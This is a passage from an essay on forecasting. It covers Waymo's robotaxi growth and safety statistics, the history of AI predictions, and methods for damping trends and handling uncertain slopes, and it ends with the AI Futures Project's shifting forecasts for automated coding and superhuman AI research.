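Driverless taxis did eventually arrive. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and could reach a million by early 2026 if that rate continued. Growth then slowed, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's November figure as more than half a million rides a week.

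Waymo's rides doubled about every five months until April 2025. At that pace, they would have exceeded three million a week by November 2026. Todd and Cotra were wrong to expect AI's recent pace to ease, but the same caution would have helped in forecasting Waymo's growth. The business also remains geographically concentrated. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September, and that nearly half the miles its cars drove there were without a passenger.

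Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, which is now enough to draw some conclusions about injuries. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They also had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

The first comparison rests on about 180 Waymo crashes, enough to measure the company's rate to within about 15%, while the second rests on about three. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles that also found a reduction.

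Evidence about deaths is still thin. Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's report, the leading company's fleet had driven slightly less than the 275 million miles the easiest version of their test requires. Those miles also come from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current cars. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped, and the figures for human drivers leave out freeways.

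Waymo's driverless cars had problems on freeways in 2026. The company had offered passengers freeway trips in California since November 2025. It paused them in May after several cars drove into construction zones, and restarted them in late July, as *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

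Two recalls followed, each apparently covering the entire fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes and came after 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November. At the end of November, Waymo had no remedy except to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision and that Waymo had already updated the software.

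Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include them even if it covered freeways. They show how hard it is to confirm that a rare problem has gone away. Waymo changed its cars after the freeway incidents in May, but the incidents happened again. Federal investigators are also examining why its cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after an update meant to prevent it.

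The optimists of the 2010s were right that computers would learn to drive, as the early signs suggested. But the dates they predicted were years too early, and driverless travel on freeways still hasn't arrived.

### Have AI forecasters always been too optimistic?

The missed forecasts about driverless cars don't show that every hopeful forecast about AI needs a discount. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that over-optimism about human-level AI was concentrated between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978.

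Even then, experts disagreed more than the famous quotations suggest. A 1970 magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. In 1984, senior researchers were already warning that expectations were too high. Muehlhauser cautions that most of the individual forecasts collected so far come from three small groups, so they are a poor basis for a general rule about bias.

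The history better supports a narrower warning against the "first-step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a simple program that works is already on the way to real machine intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article on this fallacy. Some early researchers thought a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Computers became great chess players, but that brought them no closer to most other human work. Whittaker's team likewise solved the problem DARPA had set, but much of the problem of city driving remained.

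The benchmark forecasts that proved too low involved no such gap. People who predicted a FrontierMath score were predicting the result of the same test a year later, and companies could run the test as often as they liked to see what still needed work. Using a benchmark score to forecast the automation of whole jobs, which Erdil and Lifland disagree about, is closer to the driverless-car problem. The six cars that finished in 2007 drove a total of 360 miles on a course with no pedestrians. To carry the public, driverless cars had to match human drivers, who average one death per 92 million miles, on streets where a lane may be closed or an officer may wave traffic through a red light.

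## A worked model of forecasting an unknown date

The companies that promised driverless taxis missed by years. A discount based on days remaining could not have corrected their forecasts, because they were trying to predict the date itself. A small model shows what happens to damping when the date is unknown. Its numbers are invented, but they start close to METR's figures for January 2026.

Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of five hours, and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 160 hours, about a working month. That is 32 times as long, or five doublings. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same space, steady exponential growth is a straight line. If the horizon doubles every four months, the line has a slope m of 0.25 doublings a month. (In the polling model, m was the stable level.) The distance a is five doublings, so the wait is

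a / m = 5 / 0.25 = 20 months

and the forecast date is September 2027.

The forecaster may have the wrong starting level or the wrong slope. If the true level is half a doubling lower, the date is two months later, however far away the target is. An error in the slope shifts the date more as the target gets further away. If the horizon doubles every seven months rather than every four, five doublings take 35 months instead of 20, and ten take 70 instead of 40.

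In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox argues on similar grounds that it hardly matters whether the best model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16, and that policymakers should watch the slope. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows from 12 to 16 hours in less than two months.

### Short records give poor slopes

The slope is also hard to measure. Gould, in *chi^2 and Linear Fits*, a set of lecture notes for astronomy students, derives how far a fitted slope is likely to be off. For n readings spread evenly over a span L, each with noise variance v, the variance of the slope is about

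12v / (nL²)

Because the span is squared, doubling it reduces the variance more than doubling the number of readings. Taking twice as many readings in the same year halves the variance, while spreading the original number over two years cuts it to a quarter. The table assumes one reading a month, each typically off by half a doubling (v = 0.25), and a measured slope of 0.25. The last two columns show the results if the slope is off by its typical error in either direction.

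| Length of record | Typical error in the slope | Doubling time | Wait for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.118 | 2.7 to 7.6 months | 14 to 38 months |
| 12 months | 0.042 | 3.4 to 4.8 months | 17 to 24 months |
| 24 months | 0.015 | 3.8 to 4.3 months | 19 to 21 months |

These figures assume that the noise in one reading is unrelated to the noise in the next. When errors persist from reading to reading, a trend takes longer to detect, as Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) found for environmental data in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*.

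They also assume the true path is a straight line. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits curves of several shapes to METR's results and finds that the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

Progress itself may also be irregular. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a steady drift, so a lucky year lowers the cost for good. They tested this on 53 technologies by pretending to stand at past dates and forecasting what came next. Leaving out a correction for small samples, the expected squared error for a forecast τ years ahead, based on N past yearly changes, is proportional to

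τ + τ²/N

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. With five past changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead, and the second is four times the first twenty years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that the formula described the actual errors well, although they had dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement. In a random walk like this, more readings within the same year barely improve the forecast, because the noise is in the progress itself.

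### Shrinking the slope and keeping the level

A forecaster with a short record should therefore pull the measured slope toward a prior slope:

slope = prior slope + w × (measured slope − prior slope)

w = P / (P + 12v/(nL²))

Here P is the variance of the prior slope. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's update for 2026, gives two real slopes. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months, or 0.143 doublings a month. For models from 2024 on, the post gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or 0.286 doublings a month. METR had noted signs of the faster pace earlier, when only six data points supported it.

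Suppose those six readings covered a year, with the same noise as in the table, and the forecaster considered the old slope equally uncertain. Then w is 0.5, the slope is 0.214, and the doubling time is 4.7 months. Five doublings would take about 23 months, compared with 17.5 at the fast pace and 35 at the slow one. With 12 readings over two years, w rises to 0.89. **The discount shrinks as the record grows, and a forecaster can measure the record without knowing when the target will be reached.**

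Shrinking the slope leaves past gains intact. The post forecast that the pace would return to seven months per doubling in 2026 or 2027, but calculated that two years at the faster pace would still leave models with horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied. A forecaster who damped the level toward the old trend would discard most of that tenfold gain, even though a slower pace doesn't make existing systems worse.

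### Damped trends

Business forecasters have a standard method for distrusting a slope. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, start from a method that keeps a running estimate of a quantity's level and slope, updates both with each new observation, and extends the slope in a straight line. They add a parameter φ, usually between 0 and 1, that makes the expected growth fade:

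forecast k months ahead = level + (φ + φ² + … + φᵏ) × slope

If φ is 0.9, next month's rise is 90% of the current slope, the following month's is 81%, and so on. If φ is 1, the forecast is a straight line, and if φ is 0, it stays at today's level.

Gardner and McKenzie tested the method on 1,001 series of sales, economic and population data. Damping reduced the average error only slightly for forecasts one step ahead, from 8.7% to 8.3%, but more for forecasts 18 steps ahead, from 24.8% to 21.7%. Straight-line forecasts had tended to overshoot. In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) recalls developing the method while working for the US Navy, which was worried about overestimating demand for spare parts.

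Unlike PollyVote's formula, a damped trend keeps the current level and shrinks only the slope toward zero, which makes it better suited to AI than poll damping. But the total forecast rise approaches a limit of φ/(1 − φ) times the slope, so the forecast may never reach the target and would then give no date.

The next table applies the method to the five-hour horizon, using the logarithmic scale and a slope of 0.25. Gardner interprets φ/(1 − φ) as the average time a trend lasts before it changes.

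| φ per month | Average life of the trend | Wait for 160 hours | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 20 months | 320 hours |
| 0.98 | 49 months | 26 months | 131 hours |
| 0.96 | 24 months | 44 months | 67 hours |
| 0.95 | 19 months | Never | 51 hours |

Between the last two rows, the fixed-date forecast falls by about a quarter, but the predicted date goes from 44 months away to never. Nobody could estimate φ from a few years of AI results precisely enough to choose between 0.95 and 0.96.

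The forecast also depends on using a logarithmic scale. If the horizon rose from 2.5 to five hours over the past four months, extending that rise as a straight line in hours gives only 17.5 hours 20 months from now, even without damping. Gardner and McKenzie's formula can produce exponential growth if φ is above 1, but they call that setting probably dangerous for automatic use.

### When damping a trend errs low

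In *Golden rule of forecasting*, Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015) advise forecasters to be conservative. Armstrong and Graefe also belong to the team behind PollyVote. In eight papers reviewed in the article, damping trends reduced errors by 12% on average. But the article defines "conservative" as staying consistent with everything already known about the situation, which sometimes means predicting a large change.

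Their example is Moore's law, the observation that computer performance doubles roughly every two years. It had held for more than half a century, and its causes seemed likely to persist, so they did not consider it conservative to forecast a slowdown without strong evidence that those causes had changed. They also advise against damping when something, such as a much better product, is about to speed up growth.

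Damping therefore makes forecasts too low when growth is steady and its causes persist. Gardner and McKenzie found that a rival system, which damped every trend, made long-range forecasts well below the actual values for series with strong growth. Their own method estimates φ from the data. In a smaller test, where most of the yearly series had strong trends, it damped only about a fifth of those series.

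The record of AI time horizons is much shorter than that of Moore's law, and the faster pace dates only from 2024. Armstrong and colleagues advise damping the trend when a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, so their rule would apply to a forecast for 2030 based on the pace since 2024. Gardner considers that rule too cautious. He often forecasts airline reward redemptions further ahead than his relevant data go back, and has good reasons to expect growth throughout.

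They disagree more sharply about recent changes of pace. Armstrong and colleagues would damp a short-term trend toward the long-term one when the two point in different directions, because the longer record contains more information. Gardner knows of no evidence for this and points out that every lasting change begins as a short-term departure from the old trend. AI's old and new trends both point upward, so the rule doesn't strictly apply, but the same disagreement applies to how much to trust the acceleration.

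Gardner also quotes Stephen Schnaars, whose 1989 book *Megamistakes* reviewed 30 years of forecasts about new products and technologies. Schnaars warned readers to be especially suspicious of accelerating growth, because forecasts based on it had produced the largest errors. A forecaster who followed that advice in 2024 would have distrusted an acceleration that Epoch AI later confirmed on three of the four measures it used.

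The best argument for damping a trend is that a specific cause of it is running out. *METR Time Horizons* attributed the fast pace partly to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could no longer expand that training as quickly once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. This reasoning justified some damping, although the post also said that progress could speed up instead, for example if AI made the companies' own research faster.

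### Why slow progress stretches the late tail

Even a forecaster who knows the slope exactly can't know the date exactly, because progress comes in bursts and lulls. Suppose the horizon follows a random walk that drifts upward at m doublings a month, with volatility s, so that each month adds a random step with variance s². The time it takes to cover the distance a then follows what statisticians call the inverse Gaussian distribution, as Pärna (2011), in *Inverse Gaussian Distribution*, explains. Its mean and variance are

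mean = a / m

variance = a × s² / m³

*On the streaming model for redshift-space distortions* (2017), an astrophysics paper that applies the same mathematics to moving particles, traces the distribution to a 1915 article by Erwin Schrödinger.

Here is a rough derivation of the cube. The walk takes about a/m months, during which random steps build up a variance of s² × a/m in doublings. Dividing an error in doublings by m converts it to months, so the variance is divided by m², which gives a × s²/m³.

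With s at 0.25 and a target five doublings away, the wait depends on the pace as follows:

| Doubling time | Mean wait | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 2.9 months |
| 4 months | 20 months | 4.5 months |
| 8 months | 40 months | 12.6 months |

If progress is half as fast, the wait doubles but the error in the forecast date nearly triples. This is because a lull that leaves the horizon half a doubling behind delays the date by four months instead of two, and a longer wait leaves time for more lulls.

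Suppose the forecaster gives equal chances to doubling times of four and eight months. The median wait is then about 26 months, and the middle 80% of possible waits runs from about 16 to 50 months. That range extends more than twice as far above the median as below it, although each random step was equally likely to help or hurt. A few very long waits pull the mean up to 30 months.

A short record makes the tail even worse. If the forecaster has only the six-month record in the first table, there is about a 2% chance that the true slope is zero or negative. The target might then never be reached, so the mean wait has no finite value. The median is still 20 months, which is why forecasters should report medians and ranges for dates rather than averages.

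Real progress may also slow over time. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data could leave its forecasters less confident if the data pointed to later dates. Their uncertainty would then spread over more years, partly because computing power and the research workforce are expected to grow more slowly later.

### A discount that depends on its own answer

Now suppose a forecaster tries to copy PollyVote and trusts a new reading more as the target gets closer. The invented rule is

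weight = 12 / (12 + months left)

The weight is the share of the surprise that the forecaster accepts, or one minus the damping factor. A reading taken a year before the target gets a weight of 0.5.

The forecaster expects a horizon of five hours, with 20 months left, and a new system gets 12 hours. That is 2.4 times as long as expected, or 1.26 doublings more. To find the weight, the forecaster needs to know how many months are left. But the reading changes that number, and by how much depends on the weight:

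months left = 4 × (5 − 1.26 × weight)

Because the weight and the months left depend on each other, we find them by guessing a weight, calculating the months left, recalculating the weight, and repeating until both numbers stop changing. The table shows the results for the 12-hour reading and for an equally surprising low reading of 2.1 hours, which is 2.4 times shorter than expected. For the low reading, the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus.

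| Step | 12 hours: months left | Weight | 2.1 hours: months left | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0 | 0.375 | 20.0 | 0.375 |
| First recalculation | 18.1 | 0.399 | 21.9 | 0.354 |
| Settled | 18.0 | 0.400 | 21.8 | 0.355 |

The high reading ends up with a weight of 0.40 and the low one with 0.36. The two readings are equally noisy and equally far from what the forecaster expected, but the rule gives the high one more weight because it makes the target look closer. Polls don't have this problem because the election date is fixed.

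The gap is small here, but it is larger when the target is closer. If the target were 20 hours, two doublings away, the same readings would get weights of 0.74 and 0.53.

Two forecasters who agree about how noisy METR's test is could still give the same result different weights because they expected different dates. Someone who expects a doubling every eight months, for example, starts with 40 months left and gives the 12-hour reading a weight of only 0.24.

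The forecaster could stop at the first step and use 0.375 for both readings. That removes the bias toward good news, but the weight still depends on the expected date, so the person who expects slow progress would start at 0.23. A more basic objection is that the best AI systems' ability, unlike a poll lead, has no stable level to return to.

### Weighting by noise

One repair is to drop the months left and weight a reading by its precision alone, as in the polling model:

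weight = V / (V + v)

If the forecaster thinks the five-hour estimate could easily be off by one doubling, the variance V of that estimate is 1. The two readings then get equal weight whenever they are equally noisy, whatever date the forecaster expects.

METR's real readings vary in how noisy they are. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, implies a typical error of about 0.9 doublings, which gives a weight of 0.55. Its interval for o3, at two hours, implies an error of only about 0.4 doublings, because METR had many more tasks of that length. A reading near two hours would therefore get a weight of about 0.86. Unlike the circular rule, the noise rule gives the high reading less weight, for a reason anyone can check against METR's task list.

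The noise rule accounts only for error in the reading, not for changes in pace, so a forecaster still needs a separate estimate of the slope and a wider range for more distant dates. The rule also gives a reading too much weight if the published interval leaves out shared errors or the gap between test tasks and real work.

### Asking about fixed dates

The other repair is to ask how likely it is that the horizon will be at least 160 hours at the end of 2026, 2027, 2028 and so on. Each question has a known number of months left, t, which no reading can change. If errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, the chance is

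Φ((m × t − a) / √(V + P × t² + s² × t))

where Φ converts the result into a probability, as in the polling examples. The three terms under the root are the uncertainty about today's level, about the slope and about future shocks.

The next table starts from five hours in January 2026. It assumes typical errors of half a doubling in the level and 0.06 doublings a month in the slope, with the same volatility as before.

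| End of | Months from start | Chance if the expected doubling time is 4 months | Chance if it is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12 | 5% | Under 1% |
| 2027 | 24 | 70% | 21% |
| 2028 | 36 | 93% | 52% |
| 2029 | 48 | 98% | 71% |

(The chance that the horizon will have touched 160 hours at some point before each date is slightly higher, since a random walk can cross a line and dip back.)

By the end of 2028, uncertainty about the slope contributes about two-thirds of the variance under the square root, and uncertainty about today's level contributes only 3%, so measuring the current horizon more precisely would hardly improve the forecast. At either pace, the chance passes 50% when m × t equals a. More uncertainty in this model therefore spreads out the possible dates without moving the median.

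Fixed dates also let forecasters group all their two-year forecasts about AI, whatever year they made them, and check how far those forecasts tended to miss, much as election forecasters group polls by days before the vote. Nobody has a long enough record yet, but if one showed that early readings needed a discount, forecasters could apply it without circular reasoning.

The conversion loses some information. At the slower pace, there is a 29% chance that the horizon will still be under 160 hours at the end of 2029, and the table doesn't show whether the remaining wait is likely to be one year or ten. A yes-or-no question also gives the same answer, "no", for a horizon of 155 hours as for one of ten hours. Forecasters can avoid that by predicting the horizon itself on each date, but then a reader who wants to know when AI will reach 160 hours has to infer the date from those predictions.

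Four yearly questions are also far from independent tests of a forecaster, because a single burst of progress in 2027 could make the answers for 2027, 2028 and 2029 all yes. And fixing the date doesn't define a vague threshold such as "automating coding".

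## The AI Futures Project's moving date for automated coding

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will automate coding, explains each change to the date, and grades its old predictions. Its record shows how the forecast date for reaching a capability threshold moves over time, and how much of that movement comes from new evidence.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that made the group known, describes AI automating a leading company's coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a median of 2028, up from 2027 the previous summer. Forecasts of dates have a long tail of later dates, so the most likely year usually comes before the median.

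Since December 2025 the group's main milestone has been the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The earlier milestone, the Superhuman Coder, was somewhat harder to reach. It required an AI to match what a company's coding staff could do if there were 30 copies of each coder, all as good as the company's best coder and working 30 times as fast.

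In November 2026 the group switched to an even harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The table gives each forecaster's median.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman Coder | 2028 | 2030 | – |
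| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, with no deliberate slowdown | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, with no deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's 2028 date was for the start of very rapid AI progress in general, so it matches the milestone only loosely. The changes of milestone also make the shifts in the group's forecasts look smaller than they were. The group moved its dates later in December despite choosing an easier milestone, and earlier in November despite choosing a harder one.

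### December 2025: a new model moves the date back

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the calculation behind the scenario. With Lifland's median inputs, the old calculation had put the Superhuman Coder in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. The group traced the five years to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
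| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mainly time horizons | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the delay came directly from time horizons growing more slowly than predicted. Most of the rest came from rebuilding the model. The old version did not account for each improvement in AI software taking more research than the last, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. New readings caused so little of this revision that discounting them would hardly have changed it.

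Lifland's own median moved by only about two years. He had already set his 2025 forecast later than the old model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He did the same with the new model, setting his forecast for the Automated Coder at mid-2032 instead of the model's late 2030.

### Early 2026: new readings bring it forward

By April the forecasters had moved their date for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, this time mainly because of evidence. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the faster trend in METR's time horizons. METR's revised task suite also showed faster growth than the old one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

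Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. Opus 4.6 prompted the change, but the change reflected his judgement about what a time horizon means rather than a measurement.

The faster doubling time probably mattered more. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and a working year of 2,000 hours is nearly 11 doublings away. On a plain exponential trend, saving 1.5 months per doubling brings the date forward by 16 months. Lowering the target from three years to one saves only about six. (The group's model gives somewhat different figures because its trend steepens.)

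In December, Kokotajlo thought progress was more likely than not to slow down within a year or two, because companies couldn't keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. Like Todd and Cotra, he discounted the recent pace, but four months later he gave it more weight.

### Grading the scenario

The group also uses its scenario as a schedule. It compares actual progress with the predictions and stretches the remaining dates to match. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) includes these results:

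| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical fast run of the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the scenario's published graph, which contained an error.

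The group estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. It averaged by category of prediction because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and it didn't want those to dominate the result. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%.

In the scenario, AI automates coding about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months, until December 2027. The AI Futures Project then moved the date to mid-2028 because it expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

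A critic quoted by Second Thoughts objects that the average is weak evidence of real usefulness. The group itself estimates that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the group had predicted. It had mostly lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up, so the low figure partly reflects a bad starting point. The group replies that AI companies' revenue has since exceeded its prediction.

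In August the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the new estimate is not directly comparable to the earlier one.

### Why the August update relied on speed-up

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the existing dates forward by roughly half a year. The larger change was in their evidence, where they now gave the most weight to uplift, or how many times faster a company's software engineers work with AI.

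When using time horizons, the forecasters had to guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. In December, Kokotajlo's estimate was three years and Lifland's was about 125 years, according to a reader's exchange with the AI Futures Project. They also had to guess whether the trend would steepen. Without the assumption that it would, Kokotajlo's December model gave a date of 2034, five years later than with it.

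Uplift has a clearer finish line, and the group expects its growth to stay closer to exponential. The simplest version of the method is

months to wait = D × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

An uplift of 1 means that AI saves no time, so subtracting 1 leaves the gain. D is the number of months the gain takes to double. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives 21 months, which puts the date in May 2028. His published median is earlier partly because the full model lets AI speed up its own development.

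Raising the target from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. By comparison, going from a three-year horizon to a 125-year horizon takes nearly two years if the horizon doubles every four months.

Current uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon, however. The next table changes only that number in Kokotajlo's calculation.

| Source of the estimate | Current uplift | Wait |
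|---|---|---|
| METR's second experiment, new developers | 1.04 | 44 months |
| METR's second experiment, returning developers | 1.2 | 33 months |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | 21 months |
| Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 4 | 13 months |

Kokotajlo based the doubling time partly on Anthropic's surveys too. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. He lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey covered a model that was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. He then chose five months, partly because colleagues thought the growth was slower. He discounted the growth rate but not the current level of uplift.

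He argued that if staff exaggerated their uplift, this wouldn't distort the doubling time as long as the exaggeration wasn't growing. But the two surveys are not closely comparable, because the first figure is a median for people chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. METR (2026), reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, judged a survey of the company's staff to be weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The formula also can't start from METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, because a negative gain has no doubling time.

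The AI Futures Project found it encouraging that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. But the three methods are less independent than they look. The group acknowledges that its forecasters may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his inputs for the full one.

### November 2026: one report moves everyone

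Between August and October, METR staff spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

Five days after METR published its report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had expected one around the end of 2028. They called METR's report the biggest reason for the change. They calculated that it implied AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

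The estimate is noisy. Lorica reports that METR's figure for the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the reasoning.

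One of the group's methods kept only the simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7. In those futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's simulations had reached that speed-up, so this date comes from unusual runs of a model that METR's result had just called into question. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

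Matching the 1.7 figure so closely means hardly discounting it. Suppose a forecaster had expected a speed-up of 1.2, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. METR's staff said they would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If we treat that range as a 90% interval, and AI's share of the acceleration as equally uncertain, weighting the forecaster's estimate and the 1.7 figure by precision gives a speed-up of about 1.4. That would still justify an earlier date, but a smaller change than the group made.

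### Did the group overreact?

After the December update, a reader told the group that it had lost some trust by shifting from 2027 to 2031. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo pointed out that the group's medians were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario. Within a year, the group was forecasting 2027 for a harder milestone.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a test for this kind of record in 1987. If a forecast already uses everything the forecaster knows, only news can change it, and nobody can predict which way news will point. Earlier revisions should therefore be no help in predicting the next one:

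next revision = a + b × last revision + error

For an efficient forecast, a and b are both 0. If b is negative, the forecaster tends to reverse earlier moves, which suggests overreaction. If b is positive, the forecaster tends to keep moving in the same direction, which suggests that they react too slowly.

Kokotajlo moved his date later twice, counting the move from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario appeared, and then earlier three times. In three of the four pairs of consecutive moves, both moves went in the same direction. If anything, this suggests that he reacted slowly to news. But if each direction were a coin toss, at least three pairs would match 31% of the time, and all four would match 6% of the time. Lifland's revisions add little evidence because he was responding to the same news, and the changes of milestone make the record even harder to interpret.

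The test also works poorly on medians, because it applies to averages and probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to 2028 and a 40% chance to 2040, and will learn next year which is right. The median is now 2028, and it will either stay there or jump to 2040. On average it will move almost five years later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A series of probabilities for a fixed date, such as the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028, would avoid this problem.

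Kokotajlo's own comments are better evidence. In December 2025 he wrote that private information pointed to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he revisited it in one to three months. An efficient forecast would already have included that expected change, so he probably reacted too slowly on this occasion.

The critics' main complaint is about November. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely accepted METR's findings at first but later decided people were updating too quickly. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training models as the explanation, but not in computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that doubling its usual growth rate could make progress 1.24 times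 as fast without any extra help from AI.

Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, which reached 12 in one informal poll. By Tadepalli's calculation, even an uplift of 7 would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the typical answer implied an uplift of only about 1.3. But OpenAI compared its newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 figure leaves out whatever help the older model gave.

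Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and others are belatedly accepting evidence that AI companies had been describing for months. Mowshowitz asks whether forecasters should be so sensitive to a particular set of points on METR's graph, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

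The group had answered a more general version of the charge in April, when it introduced its earlier dates with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Being willing to move either way is necessary for an efficient forecast, but it doesn't show that each move was the right size.

Later evidence has so far favoured discounting one of the group's moves but not another. Halving the delay Kokotajlo announced in December would have brought him closer to his later forecasts, but halving April's move to an earlier date would have put him further from them. The December move came mainly from a new model and the April move mainly from new readings. Two moves are too few to establish a rule, however, and the November forecast could still be wrong.

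### An event that people can speed up or delay

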